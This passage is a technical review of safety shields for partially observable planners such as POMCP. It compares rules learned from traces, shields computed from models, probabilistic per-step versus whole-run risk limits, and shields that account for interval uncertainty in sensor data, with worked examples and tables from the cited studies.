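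In rock sampling, the shield can stop a robot from sampling a doubtful rock it is on. The unshielded trace has no examples of what the robot does next, because without the shield it would already have sampled the rock. An engineer could record new runs with the shield in place, refit the rule and repeat. Mazzi proposes updating the shield while the robot is working, if the benefit justifies the extra computation, but has not tested this.

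Another weakness of the earlier shield tests is that they may not have been independent of the training data. Mazzi writes that he used one trace of 100 runs "to train and test the shield" in the speed-control and rock-sampling problems, and Mazzi and colleagues say the same about the battery problem. The shielded planner must have made new runs, since its decisions could differ from the recorded ones. But those runs may have used the same random seeds, and therefore the same obstacles, rocks or battery use as the original trace.

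The solver has only a few numbers to fit, so it cannot adapt a rule very closely to 100 particular runs, and the effect is probably small. Using new seeds would have settled this and taken about 17 minutes for each speed-control setting.

New seeds would not reveal an error in the simulator, such as a sensor modelled as more reliable than it is. Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, address this problem by building confidence intervals for the sensor's error rates into the shield.

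### Learning the form of the rule as well

If an expert cannot write a template, a program can look for the form of the rule too. Inductive logic programming searches for short logical rules that explain a set of examples. Meli, Mazzi and colleagues applied it to POMCP traces in *From POMDP executions to policy specifications* (2022). They recorded 1,000 rock-sampling runs on a 12 by 12 grid with four rocks and kept those whose return was at least average, which gave them 8,487 examples for each action. Each example describes the robot's situation and records whether the planner took that action.

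The expert still supplies the vocabulary, including the distance to each rock, the probability that it is valuable and the share of rocks already sampled. The learning program, ILASP, selects which of these conditions to use and sets their numerical thresholds. It learned that the robot should sample its target rock if the robot is standing on that rock, has not already sampled it, and assigns at least a 90% probability to its being valuable. Someone who knows the problem can check this rule as easily as one from a template. However, the idea of a "target" rock also came from the researchers rather than the traces.

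The learned rules explained at least 73% of the examples, and they stopped changing only once ILASP had 80% of the data. Mazzi and colleagues wrote in 2023 that inductive logic programming needed a "significantly larger dataset" than templates to produce reliable results and was hard to combine with safety and risk requirements.

Having more rules to choose from explains only part of the need for extra data. Suppose a program chooses among a million candidate rules, one of which matches the planner exactly. A rule that is wrong more than 5% of the time has a chance below 0.95ⁿ of fitting n independent examples. With 328 examples, the chance that at least one such rule among the million fits them all is below 5%. The Verona group probably needed thousands because no short rule matches POMCP exactly, POMCP's decisions within a run are not independent, and some important situations are rare.

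In 2024, Meli and colleagues tested how the amount of data affects the learned rules by comparing rules from random subsets of 200, 400, 600 and 800 runs with the final rules from all 1,000. On average, the rules differed from the final ones by 41%, 34%, 17% and 0%, measured as the share of conditions that appeared in only one of the two versions. The rule for sampling a rock was already in its final form at 200 runs, while the rule for leaving the grid still differed by 82% at 600. These percentages are not entirely reliable, because the printed rule for moving south is the same at 200 and 600 runs, yet its reported difference from the final rule is 83% in one case and 0% in the other.

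More data did not always produce better behaviour, as the planner earned less with rules learned from 600 runs than with rules learned from 400. The 600-run rules made any unsampled rock a target if it had at most an 80% chance of being valuable, which included rocks that were almost certainly worthless. The 400-run rules made a rock the target only when the robot was already standing on it. Meli and colleagues found this likely cause by reading the rules, which is an advantage of a readable format. But they already knew from the lower returns that something was wrong, and an engineer checking the rules before deployment might not have that warning.

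The number of runs needed also depends on the problem. In PacMan, cutting the number to 200 did not change the learned rules. Although 1,000 runs is a lot compared with templates, it is far fewer than the roughly 20,000 needed by a neural network that Meli and colleagues trained on rock sampling. Training the network took an hour and a half, while recording the traces and learning the rules took about 20 minutes.

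The team also tested bad rules, learned from 1,000 runs of a planner with only 1,024 particles. These rules suggested heading for any unsampled rock within two cells, whatever its likely value, and leaving the grid too readily. They did little harm when POMCP used them as suggestions. When the team instead limited the random part of the simulations to actions the rules suggested, returns fell dramatically. This shows how much damage a badly learned rule can do when the planner has to follow it, although it was not a test of a shield, since POMCP could still choose any real action.

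In 2025, Veronese and colleagues extended the learning method to rules that also cover time. They learned the rules in simple settings, such as small maps with few ghosts, and then used them to guide the planner in harder ones. They took examples only from parts of a run where the planner took the same action at least twice in a row, so a single evasive move would not provide an example, even if it saved the run.

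## A shield computed from a complete model

Every rule so far came from a trace, and traces omit many of the beliefs the planner could hold. Sheng and colleagues shield the same planner, POMCP, but compute the shield from a model that lists every move the robot could make, without traces or templates. The shield enforces the requirement that the robot reach a goal state with probability one and enter an unsafe state with probability zero.

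The example is a robot on a 6 by 6 grid with four rooms. It starts in the top left corner and has to reach a flag in the bottom right. The floor is slippery, so each move takes the robot one cell with probability 0.8 and two cells with probability 0.2. Noisy sensors also make its position uncertain. Four cells contain obstacles, including the fifth cell of the top row. In one run without a shield, the robot slides from the third cell of that row into the obstacle in the fifth.

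### Why only the possible states matter

A belief is winning if at least one policy meets the requirement from that belief. Sheng and colleagues find winning beliefs with the method that Junges, Jansen and Seshia developed in *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* (2020). The method uses the fact that whether a belief is winning depends only on which states are possible, not on their probabilities.

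A policy's chance of success from a belief is the average of its chances from each possible state, weighted by the belief. No chance can exceed 1, so the average is 1 only if the policy is certain to succeed from every possible state. Success then remains certain if the weights change, as long as no new state becomes possible. A robot that is 99% sure of being in the second cell and gives the third 1% therefore needs the same protection as one that gives each of the two cells 50%.

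This reduces infinitely many beliefs to a finite number of sets, but n states can form up to 2ⁿ − 1 of them. One test grid with 65 states had about 3 × 10¹⁷ sets to consider.

### How a solver finds the winning sets

Junges and colleagues avoid listing all the sets by using Z3, the solver that also fills in the Verona templates. Their algorithm builds a collection of winning sets:

1. Start with the goal states.
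2. Ask the solver for a simple policy, which chooses its action from the current observation alone, and for a new set of states from which that policy wins. The policy must never lead to an unsafe state. The solver also gives each state a number, and some possible next state must always have a lower one, so that a path leads down to the goal.
3. Add the new set to the collection, and treat the policy as a "shortcut", an extra action that takes the robot from that set straight to the goal.
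4. Repeat until the solver finds nothing new.

Shortcuts combine simple policies into more complicated ones. In a small maze, for example, three cells look the same to the robot, but it has to go south from the middle one and north from the other two. No policy based only on the current observation can do this. With shortcuts, the solver can send the robot north from the outer cells and then switch to a policy it has already found for the cells above.

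The algorithm may miss winning sets that need a policy with more memory, which would make the shield too strict but not unsafe. Junges and colleagues did not see this happen in their tests. The algorithm finished all 12 test cases within 15 minutes each, while a standard model checker working on the sets finished only three.

The finished shield allows an action only if every set of states it could lead to is in the collection. Suppose the robot might be in the second or third cell of the top row. Moving east could take it to the third, fourth or fifth cell, and the fifth has an obstacle, so the shield blocks the move. The shield also blocks moves that do no immediate harm but leave no safe way to the goal. In the battery problem, the Verona group's expert had to do this kind of look-ahead by hand.

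### Two ways to join the shield to the search

Sheng and colleagues tried two ways of adding the shield to POMCP. In one, called prior pruning, the program simulates each action from the current particles before the search begins and removes any action that leads to a set outside the collection. This filters only the first move, as the Verona shield does.

On-the-fly backtracking also checks the later moves. Each node in the search tree stores the particles that simulations have brought there. Whenever a simulation adds a particle, the program retests the node's set and removes the action that led there if the set is no longer winning. POMCP's averages then depend less on futures that the shield would forbid.

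### Splitting the shield into parts

Large models take too long to solve as a whole, so Sheng and colleagues also compute the shield in parts. In the grid, each room becomes a separate model, which also includes any cells outside the room that the robot can reach in one move. The program starts with the room that contains the flag. It then works backwards through the neighbouring rooms and treats an exit as a goal if the robot can safely continue from it.

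Splitting can rule out safe routes. In another grid, the robot is in the fourth cell of the top row, just inside the second room. If it moves east, it may slide into an obstacle, and if it moves south, it will probably hit another. But it can return to the first room and keep trying until it slides over the fourth cell into the fifth, which eventually happens with probability one. This route may cross between the rooms many times, and neither room's model contains all of it. The split shield therefore rejects the fourth cell, although the whole shield accepts it.

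Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025), in *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, split a learning agent's shield into parts in a similar way and allow only the actions that every part allows. On a maze with 257 states, this cut the computation time from 6,314 seconds to 1,504. It also solved a pursuit problem with 49,235 states, for which computing a single shield ran out of time. They claim to handle problems a hundred times larger, but where their results give the full size of both models, the larger is at most about five times the size of the smaller. They prove that no allowed action leads to an unsafe state, but not that the parts will always agree on at least one action.

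### Safe runs, and some that probably never arrived

Sheng and colleagues tested POMCP on three kinds of grid problem, in which a robot had to avoid obstacles, keep its battery charged while avoiding obstacles, or avoid sampling dangerous rocks. Reaching the target added 1,000 to the reward, and most actions subtracted 1. POMCP ran 40,000 simulations per decision and started with 10,000 particles. Each figure below is an average over 10 runs, and a dash means the program could not compute the shield within an hour.

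| Problem | States | Unsafe visits per run, no shield | Return, no shield | Whole shield, pruning | Whole shield, backtracking | Split shield, pruning | Split shield, backtracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacles, 6 × 6 | 37 | 1.0 | 979 | 930 | 968 | 922 | 969 |
| Obstacles, 8 × 8 | 65 | 2.0 | 972 | 977 | 980 | 963 | 980 |
| Obstacles, 9 × 9 | 82 | 1.9 | 974 | 944 | 962 | 939 | 964 |
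| Refuelling, 6 × 6 | 272 | 20.4 | 861 | 796 | 940 | 913 | 918 |
| Refuelling, 9 × 9 | 470 | 40.0 | 742 | −262 | 905 | −260 | 761 |
| Refuelling, 12 × 12 | 1,081 | 192.1 | −199 | – | – | −248 | 934 |
| 3 rocks, 6 × 6 | 4,157 | 0.7 | 1,001 | 493 | 1,021 | 841 | 1,062 |
| 4 rocks, 8 × 8 | 37,000 | 0.5 | 1,013 | – | – | 407 | 1,092 |
| 6 rocks, 9 × 9 | 1.2 million | 1.9 | 1,008 | – | – | −119 | 540 |

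The robot never entered an unsafe state with any of the shields. Ten runs per setting are weak evidence on their own, so the case for safety depends mainly on the proof.

Sheng and colleagues call the extra planning time negligible. In the 6 by 6 rock problem, planning time per decision nearly doubled, but only from 0.16 to about 0.3 seconds. In the smallest refuelling problem, pruning cut it from 0.84 to 0.14 seconds because POMCP had fewer actions to search.

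The negative returns are more worrying. Reaching the target gives a reward of 1,000, so a robot that never enters an unsafe state and still averages −262 probably failed to arrive in most or all of its runs. Sheng and colleagues write that staying among the winning sets guarantees the whole requirement, including reaching the target, but Junges and colleagues proved this only for policies that keep trying every allowed action whenever the same situation recurs. A random policy does this, but POMCP picks the action with the best average return and could keep circling without ever reaching the target.

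Even a policy that meets this condition may take a very long time to reach the goal. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) tested shields of this kind on learning agents in six problems. During learning, agents without a shield violated the requirement in an average of 3,153 of 5,000 episodes, and shielded agents never did. But in a game with a faster pursuer, a shielded agent that moved at random had only an 8% chance of reaching the goal, with episodes normally limited to 100 steps.

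### What the model has to get right

The shield ignores probabilities, so the model's probabilities need not be accurate. If the robot slips 40% of the time instead of 20%, the winning sets stay the same. The dusty sensor that made the 90% rule fail in the warehouse aisle would not affect this shield either, because a false "no obstacle" report was already possible in the model.

Leaving a possible outcome out of the model is much more serious. If the model omitted slipping, the shield would let the robot move east from the third cell, and the robot would hit the obstacle one time in five.

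Carr and colleagues proved which errors in the model's list of moves are harmless. For the robot to avoid unsafe states, the model must include every move that can really happen, but it may also include moves that cannot. (One sentence in their paper reverses this, but the formal definition is clear.) For the robot to reach its goal as well, the model must list exactly the real moves. If it included a move through a door that is in fact always locked, the robot could stay safe and wait there for ever. Both proofs assume a correct sensor model, so they do not cover a sensor that is modelled as perfect but occasionally fails.

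Some environments are hard to describe fully in advance, such as those with other moving agents whose behaviour is unknown. *Safe POMDP Online Planning among Dynamic Agents via Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (2024) shields POMCP in this setting by predicting the regions where those agents are likely to be and computing the shield from these regions. The protection therefore depends on the predictions.

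### When the particles leave out the true state

The proof also assumes that the shield knows every state the robot might be in. POMCP represents these states with a finite set of particles, which can leave out unlikely ones. Sheng and colleagues acknowledge this risk for prior pruning and say that a "sufficiently large" set can offer safety guarantees, but they don't specify how large.

A set of particles can omit the robot's true state. If a state has a probability of 1 in 10,000, a set of 10,000 independent particles will omit it 37% of the time, so the chance that the robot is in that state and the particles omit it is about 1 in 27,000. If the belief contains 1,000 such states, the chance that the true state is missing rises to 3.7%. An accident also requires an action that is unsafe in the missing state, so the risk of one is lower, but not zero.

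The simulated moves are samples too. Suppose 10 of the 10,000 particles are in the third cell, and the program simulates "east" once from each. There is an 11% chance that none of the ten slips into the obstacle, and the shield may then allow the move.

Missing states can only make the shield more lenient, because every subset of a winning set is also winning. They also affect backtracking, especially at nodes deep in the tree that hold few particles, but Sheng and colleagues present backtracking as safe without repeating their warning.

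Carr and colleagues avoid the problem by tracking the possible states exactly. After each action and observation, their program keeps every state that the robot could have reached and that could have produced the observation. This tracking needs only the list of possible moves and observations, which the shield computation already requires. Sheng and colleagues could have used the same tracking for the shield and kept the particles for POMCP's search.

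*Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability* (2026) keeps the particles but gives a weaker guarantee. Its safety filter ensures that the robot stays safe between two measurements with a chosen probability. To extend this guarantee over a longer period, the paper assumes that a new measurement never makes the belief itself unsafe.

### What a person can read

A Verona rule, such as "move fast if the probability of clutter is below 7%", fits on one line, whereas the computed shield is a collection of sets of states. Junges and colleagues found about 4 × 10¹⁴ winning sets for the 65-state grid. Their program stores only the largest ones, because every subset of a winning set also wins, but an engineer would learn little about how the robot will behave from even a short list of such sets.

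An engineer can still read the goal, the unsafe states and the possible moves used to compute the shield. In the example grid, the requirement is to reach one cell and avoid four others. Checking that these are the right four cells is much easier than checking a threshold of 0.910 on a belief. It is harder to check that the model includes every possible move, and an omission is easy to overlook.

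A program could also explain some of the shield's decisions. When the shield blocks a move east, the program could show the slip that ends at the obstacle. If the danger is a dead end many moves later, the explanation would have to cover every way of continuing, which may be too long for anyone to follow.

*Shielding in Resource-Constrained Goal POMDPs* (Ajdarów, Brlej and Novotný, 2023) describes partly readable shields, also for POMCP, that keep robots from running out of a resource such as battery charge. For each set of possible states and each action, the shield stores the lowest charge at which the action is safe. Each entry is a simple threshold, like a Verona rule, but it is proved correct for the model instead of being fitted to a trace. The table can still have exponentially many entries. The algorithm also determines whether any safe plan exists, so an engineer can check before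 the robot starts.

### Tasks with no risk-free route

Mazzi and colleagues object that the method of Junges and colleagues cannot accept an action with a small chance of leading to a forbidden state. Their own shields can, so they also suit problems "in which risk is unavoidable". The Verona group's four test problems show how much this matters. With a correct model and exact tracking, a probability-one shield would do the following:

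| Problem | Can the agent avoid all risk? | Effect of the shield |
|---|---|---|
| Tiger | Only by never opening a door | The starting belief is not winning, so no action passes |
| Speed control | Yes, by always driving slowly | Blocks medium and fast everywhere |
| Rock sampling | Yes, because a check at the rock is always right | Allows sampling only after such a check |
| Battery | Yes, because a full battery always lasts to the next station | Forces a recharge whenever the charge might not last |

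The objection therefore holds for the tiger and speed-control problems, where the sensors can never rule out the dangerous state. The treasure might still be on the right no matter how many roars the agent hears from there, and the shield treats a belief of 0.999 the same as one of 0.5. If the engineer dropped the goal and required only safety, the agent would listen forever. The speed-control robot would reach the end of its path, but on each stretch it would earn only a third of the reward for driving fast.

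In rock sampling and battery charging, the agent can avoid all risk with a moderate loss of performance. The rock problem that Sheng and colleagues used is similar, since the robot can learn a rock's quality with certainty from the cell next to it.

In *Ensuring Logic in the Fog*, Zhou, Gao and Yu (2026) use winning sets even when success can't be guaranteed. If only some of the possible states form a winning set, they use the total probability of those states under the current belief as a lower bound on the chance of success. In the tiger problem, "treasure left" is a winning set on its own, because the agent can open the left door. If the agent's belief gives a probability of 0.970 that the treasure is on the left, the agent can therefore succeed with probability at least 0.970.

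The set "treasure right" is also winning on its own, but adding its remaining 0.030 would be wrong because the agent cannot follow both plans. Zhou and colleagues show that an earlier method makes this kind of mistake by rewarding the planner as if it could observe the true state.

They use the lower bound as POMCP's reward, so the planner looks for the course of action with the highest proven chance of success. If it reaches a belief that is winning as a whole, it can switch to a policy that is certain to succeed in the model. Their method also covers tasks that never end, such as visiting a place again and again. For these tasks, no algorithm can decide in general whether a policy has any chance of success, but an algorithm can decide whether success with probability one is possible. The lower bound doesn't block any actions, so POMCP will still take one even if they all have a low chance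 of success.

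## Why a risk limit on each step does not limit the risk of a whole run

The 5% rule for the speed-control robot applies to one move at a time, but an engineer usually wants to know the risk of a whole run. If every step carries an independent risk q, the chance of at least one failure in n steps is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

At 1% a step, 100 steps carry a 63% chance of at least one failure. At 5%, 35 steps carry about 83%.

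The speed-control robot makes 35 decisions in a run, but its risk over the whole run is below 83% because it seldom acts at the limit. Still, to keep that risk below 5% with a per-step limit alone, the limit would have to be about 0.15%. The robot could then never drive fast, because a fast move carries a 2.8% risk even in a clear segment.

Shields that allow no risk, like those of Sheng and colleagues, avoid this problem because zero risk at every step adds up to zero risk over the whole run. The problem arises when a task can't be done without some risk.

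### The usual test for a single action

The natural requirement is that, measured from the start of a run, the probability of ever reaching a bad state is at most λ. In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) studied which shields can meet this requirement. An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a POMDP in which the planner can observe the true state. They also assume that the model is exactly right.

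Most shields for such problems descend from Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields*, who had posted an earlier version in 2018 as *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*. Their δ-shield needs two numbers. V(s) is the lowest probability of ever reaching a bad state that any policy can achieve from state s. Q(s, a) is the same probability if the planner takes action a now and acts as safely as possible afterwards. The shield allows a if

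δ · Q(s, a) ≤ V(s)

where δ is a number between 0 and 1. At δ = 1, only the safest actions pass, and at δ = 0 everything does. At δ = 0.5, an action may be up to twice as risky as the safest one. If the planner picks at random among several actions, Q is the average over them. When a choice fails the test, the shield restricts it to the safest actions.

The limit λ doesn't appear in this test, so a δ-shield can break the limit in a single step. Suppose λ is 10%, the safest action carries a risk of exactly 10%, and another action carries 20%. With δ = 0.25, the shield allows the second action because 0.25 × 0.20 is 0.05, which is less than 0.10. The test can also be far too strict. If some action carries no risk, V(s) is zero, and the shield blocks every action with any risk, however small. Heck and colleagues prove that both errors are possible for every δ and every λ strictly between 0 and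 1.

### Two risks that are acceptable only separately

An absolute limit on each action would fix those errors, but not the adding up. In a small example from the 2026 paper, an agent passes three points. At each of the first two, it can choose a cautious action with no immediate risk or a risky one that leads to a bad state 10% of the time. At the third point, it faces a 10% risk whatever it does. The limit for the run is λ = 0.2. (The paper's introduction uses 0.1 for the same example, but at that limit even one risky action would be too many.)

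| First action | Second action | Chance of reaching a bad state |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | Cautious | 0.100 |
| Risky | Cautious | 0.190 |
| Cautious | Risky | 0.190 |
| Risky | Risky | 0.271 |

The agent may therefore take either risk, but not both. At each of the first two points, V is 0.10 and Q for the risky action is 0.19, so the δ-shield allows the risky action at both points whenever δ is at most 0.526. An agent that takes both risks has a total risk of 0.271. With a higher δ, the shield blocks the risky action at both points, which also rules out the two plans that take only one risk and stay within the limit. No value of δ works, because whether the agent may take the second risk depends on whether it took the first.

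The limit on a whole run covers the chance of failure from the start, so it includes risks an agent has already survived. An agent that survives a risky first action can take the other risk at the second point and have only a 19% chance of failing from there. But out of 1,000 agents that take both risks, 100 fail at the first point, 90 at the second and 81 at the third, which is 271 in total, or about 27%.

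*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) discusses a similar example in which an agent can take a 10% risk of failure at each of four steps, and the limit for the whole run is also 10%. The shield allows an action if the lowest achievable risk after taking it is within the limit. Each risky action passes this test on its own, but an agent that takes all four fails 34% of the time. If the agent could repeat the task indefinitely, its chance of failing would approach 100%.

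Könighofer and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the original δ-shield, admit this "clear downside" but still prefer the local test. They object that a shield with a memory blocks actions because of earlier risks, "even when those risks were successfully averted". Their position is reasonable if the shield is meant to assess the agent's present situation, but the local test does not help an engineer who has promised that at most one run in ten will fail.

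Similarly, the risk over many runs can exceed the limit set for each run. If each run has a 5% chance of failure, 20 independent runs have a 64% chance of at least one failure. Whoever sets λ has to decide whether it covers a delivery, a working day or the robot's lifetime.

### Why memory is not enough

A shield that keeps a record of the run so far can handle the three-point example. But Heck and colleagues prove that, in general, no shield can both keep every planner within the limit and never interfere with a safe one. Their proof uses a problem with only five states.

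Suppose a robot enters a left or a right corridor with equal probability. In either corridor, it can take a safe action or one that is certain to end in a crash, and the risk limit is λ = 0.5. A planner that chooses the crash action in only one corridor, whichever it is, crashes with probability 0.5 and so meets the limit exactly. A planner that chooses it in both corridors always crashes.

Suppose the robot is in the left corridor and the planner chooses the crash. The shield cannot observe what the planner would have done in the right corridor. If it blocks the action, it interferes with a planner that may be within the limit. If it allows the action, it must block the crash in the right corridor, which interferes with a planner that crashes only there. A limit on probability concerns all the runs that could have happened, but a shield observes only one. With POMCP, even inspecting the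 planner would not reveal its choice in the other corridor, because POMCP would not have computed it.

The impossibility holds for every limit λ strictly between 0 and 1. At λ = 0, a classical shield achieves both aims, because a single action that could lead to a bad state puts the planner over the limit, regardless of its other actions.

Heck and colleagues therefore define two compromises. The optimistic shield treats the branches the robot did not reach as if the planner would have acted as safely as possible there. It keeps a running total of the extra risk:

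incurred risk = Σₖ P(hₖ) · (Q(sₖ, aₖ) − V(sₖ))

Here hₖ is the history up to step k, and P(hₖ) is the probability of that history under the actions taken. The shield allows an action if the total including that action stays within λ − V(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. In the three-point example, this budget is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. The first risky action uses 0.09. The second would add 0.9 × 0.09 = 0.081 and bring the total to 0.171, so the shield blocks it.

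The optimistic shield fails in the corridors. A crash in either corridor adds 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 to the risk, exactly the budget, so the shield allows a crash in both. It never interferes with a safe planner, but it guarantees only that a safe planner could have made the choices in the observed run.

The pessimistic shield assumes the planner would have acted as dangerously as possible in the unseen branches. It allows a risk only once the agent has been cautious enough to offset that assumed risk. In the three-point example, it blocks the first risky action and then allows the second. In the corridors, it blocks both crashes. It keeps every planner within the limit, but in the experiments it allowed hardly anything that a zero-risk shield would have blocked.

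### Building a safe shield from recorded runs

There is a better option between these two. In the corridors, a shield can decide beforehand to allow the crash on the left and block it on the right. Heck and colleagues call a safe shield saturated if it cannot allow any further policy without becoming unsafe. They prove that a saturated shield always exists, and there are usually many. Their method approaches one by using a log of the planner's past decisions:

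1. Start with a shield that allows only the safest actions.
2. Take one decision from the log, together with the full history that led to it.
3. Add this decision, and the earlier ones needed to reach it, to the allowed list.
4. Compute the highest risk that any planner could create while staying on the list. The calculation works backwards from the end of each recorded history and assumes the safest actions from there on.
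5. If this risk is at most λ, keep the addition. Otherwise remove it.
6. Continue with the next decision in the log.

If the log for the corridors begins with a crash on the left, step 4 gives a risk of 0.5 and the shield allows that crash. Adding a crash on the right would raise the risk to 1, so the shield rejects it. If the log were in the opposite order, the shield would allow the right-hand crash instead. An unimportant risk early in the log can therefore use up the allowance, so that the shield rejects a useful one later.

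The shield is safe after every addition. Heck and colleagues also prove that some saturated shield matches it on every decision in the log, so every refusal was necessary given what the shield had already accepted.

An online version needs no log. It starts by allowing only the safest actions and updates after each run ends, so it blocks a new risky choice the first time and may allow it in later runs. The update has to wait because a shield that updated after each step would allow a crash in whichever corridor the robot entered, having no record of the other one. It would then never block the planner that crashes in both corridors, even though each version of the shield was safe on its own.

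### What the guarantee costs

Heck and colleagues tested the shields on four models: a slippery corridor with a pit, a small and a large drone-delivery map, and a power-management problem in which a device serves requests until its battery runs out. They tested each model with three agents (a greedy one that ignored safety, a timid one and a random one) and three values of λ. The offline shields learned from a million recorded steps, in runs of 50.

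The table shows some of the results for the greedy agents. Every model had a policy with no risk, so the original δ-shield allowed no risk. The table instead uses an additive version for comparison, which limits the increase in risk rather than the ratio. "Allowed" is the share of the agent's choices that the shield let through.

| Task | Risk with no shield | Limit λ | Risk, additive δ-shield | Allowed | Risk, offline shield | Allowed | Allowed by a zero-risk shield |
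|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power management | 47.9% | 1% | 47.9% | 100% | 1.0% | 79.2% | 77.1% |
| Power management | 47.9% | 5% | 47.9% | 100% | 5.0% | 84.8% | 77.1% |
| Corridor | 12.5% | 10% | 0% | 2.0% | 10.0% | 20.2% | 2.0% |
| Small drone map | 24.0% | 20% | 24.0% | 100% | 20.0% | 65.6% | 20.7% |
| Large drone map | 91.2% | 20% | 13.9% | 91.5% | 20.0% | 74.3% | 16.0% |

In power management, the additive δ-shield had practically no effect. Overall, it exceeded the risk limit in 12 of the 36 combinations of model, agent and limit. The offline shield never exceeded the limit, and the risk it allowed was often very close to it.

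The last row shows that a local shield can also do better. On the large drone map, the additive δ-shield allowed more of the agent's choices and still had a lower risk. But it came with no guarantee, and an engineer could learn that it was safe there only by checking the whole shielded system.

Some of the restrictions were unnecessary. Without a shield, the random agent in power management had a 13.1% risk, already below the 20% limit. The offline shield still blocked 16% of its choices and cut the risk to 0.6%. Heck and colleagues do not report how many packages the drones delivered or how many requests the device served, so the effect on performance is unknown.

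The computation was practical on these models. With the greedy agents and a 20% limit, the offline shield processed between 1,600 and 2,300 queries per second, including the simulation, compared with 2,200 to 3,000 for the δ-shields and 700 to 1,800 for the online shield. A δ-shield used at most 14 megabytes of memory, while the offline and online shields used between 40 and 430. In most cases, the offline shield came close to its final permissiveness after 40,000 steps of data.

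Longer runs are harder for the shield because it stores decisions by their full history, and there are many more histories. On the small drone map, lengthening the runs from 10 steps to 200 cut the online shield's speed from 2,200 queries per second to 300.

A memoryless version, which allows an action in a state regardless of how the agent got there, needs less data and storage. It was also safe, because the method checks the worst case over the whole run before accepting each action. In power management, it sometimes allowed more than the version with memory. But on the small drone map with a 20% limit, it allowed only 24% of the greedy agent's choices, compared with 66% for the version with memory.

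### The case for local shields

Jansen and colleagues knew in 2020 that their shield could allow a sequence of bad choices that together caused a violation with high probability. They considered judging each action by the worst that could follow it, but this might leave the agent with no permitted action. They instead chose a shield that was practical for much larger problems.

Their shield looks only ten steps ahead and computes the test for each state separately, which lets many processors share the work. It also ignores everything that affects only the score. For one PacMan maze, this reduced the model from about 10⁵⁰ states to 10¹². The largest model that Heck and colleagues tested had 87,000 states.

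While an agent was learning to play, the local shield raised the share of games it won from 4% to 84% with one ghost, and from 4% to 40% with two. In a warehouse where forklifts had to avoid each other, shielding the eight crossings nearest the exit raised the success rate from 16% to 71%. These agents began with almost no skill, so the gains may be smaller for a competent planner.

The ten-step horizon also let the ghosts surround the agent slowly enough that no single move looked too dangerous until it was too late to escape. With three ghosts, the shielded agent won only 7% of its games, and with four it won none, although its average score rose from −129 to 340.

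Könighofer and colleagues compared local risk limits of 0%, 3% and 5% over the next 20 steps in a simulation where a drone delivers packages in gusty wind. Stricter limits led to fewer crashes, but the drones with 3% and 5% limits learned faster and earned more reward than both the unshielded drone and the one with a 0% limit. The drone with the 0% limit flew around a building that the others passed more closely.

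A local test is also easier to read than the offline shield, which is a long list of permitted histories. An engineer can check "drive fast only if the risk is below 5%" without knowing anything about the run.

### A running total for the speed-control robot

For some tasks, a readable rule can still limit the whole run. The speed-control robot could add up the collision risks of all its moves and follow this rule:

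- make a move only if its risk, plus the risks of all earlier moves in this run, comes to at most 5%.

Driving slowly adds nothing to the total risk, so the robot always has a permitted move. If the total never exceeds 5% in any run, the average number of collisions per run cannot exceed 0.05, and the chance of at least one collision cannot be higher than that average. This holds even if the risks are not independent, provided that the robot's beliefs and the collision probabilities are right. Unlike the optimistic shield, the rule counts each risk in full even when the situation was unlikely to arise, so it would also block both crashes in the corridor example.

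According to the published collision table, which may overstate the risks in the simulator, a fast move in a clear segment has a 2.8% chance of collision. A limit of 5% per step would therefore allow a fast move on all 35 stretches if every segment were known to be clear, and the chance of at least one collision would be 63%. Applying the 5% limit to the whole run would make the robot very slow, because two fast moves add up to 5.6%, so it could drive fast only once. A limit of 20% for the whole run would allow seven fast moves.

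## Shields that account for error in the data

A running total of risks limits the risk of a whole run only if the robot's beliefs are right, and those beliefs depend on its sensor's error rates. An engineer usually has to estimate these rates from a limited number of labelled readings. Scarbro and Mangal build a shield that accounts for the uncertainty in these estimates. They assume that the engineer knows exactly how each action changes the state but must estimate from data how often perception gets the state wrong.

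### From counts to intervals

A labelled reading is a sensor output recorded together with the true state. Suppose the engineer has n readings taken in state s, and k of them gave output o. The estimated probability of o in state s is k/n, but the true probability could be higher or lower. Scarbro and Mangal use the Clopper–Pearson interval, whose limits are

lower = BetaInv(α/2; k, n − k + 1)

upper = BetaInv(1 − α/2; k + 1, n − k)

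where BetaInv(q; a, b) is the point below which a beta distribution with parameters a and b has a share q of its probability. The interval contains the true rate with probability at least 1 − α, whatever the rate and the sample size. In the warehouse aisle, for instance, 20 "no obstacle" reports in 100 readings from a cluttered aisle give a 95% interval of 12.7% to 29.2%.

The shield needs all its intervals to contain the true values at once. If there are m intervals and each misses its true value with probability at most α/m, the chance that any of them misses is at most α. This is the union bound, and applying it makes each interval wider. TaxiNet, a benchmark in which an aircraft follows a runway's centre line by camera, has 16 states and 16 outputs, so it needs 256 intervals. If an output never occurs in 100 readings from some state, the upper limit of a single 95% interval for its rate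 is 3.6%. Splitting the 5% across 256 intervals raises that limit to 8.8%.

The experiments use a significance level of 0.05. If that level applies to each interval separately, up to 13 of the 256 intervals could be expected to miss the true value, and the union bound gives no assurance that all 256 contain it.

### From intervals to a set of beliefs

An interval POMDP is a POMDP in which each observation probability is an interval instead of a number. Any choice of probabilities within the intervals is possible, provided they add up to one for each state. The same history leads to a different belief under each choice, so the shield has to track a set of beliefs.

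Scarbro and Mangal give an example with two states, in which the robot's probability for state 1 is between 0.4 and 0.6. It then receives an output that has a probability of 0.7 to 0.9 in state 1 and 0.2 to 0.4 in state 2. The lowest new probability for state 1 combines the values least favourable to it:

0.4 × 0.7 / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 0.538

The most favourable values give 0.871. A shield that used only the midpoints would have a single belief of 0.73.

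The number of extreme cases grows exponentially with more states and longer histories. Scarbro and Mangal therefore store only a lowest and a highest probability for each state, and update them by linear programming, a standard method for optimising under linear constraints. This "envelope" contains every belief that the intervals allow, and some that they don't. It also allows for error rates that change from step to step within their intervals.

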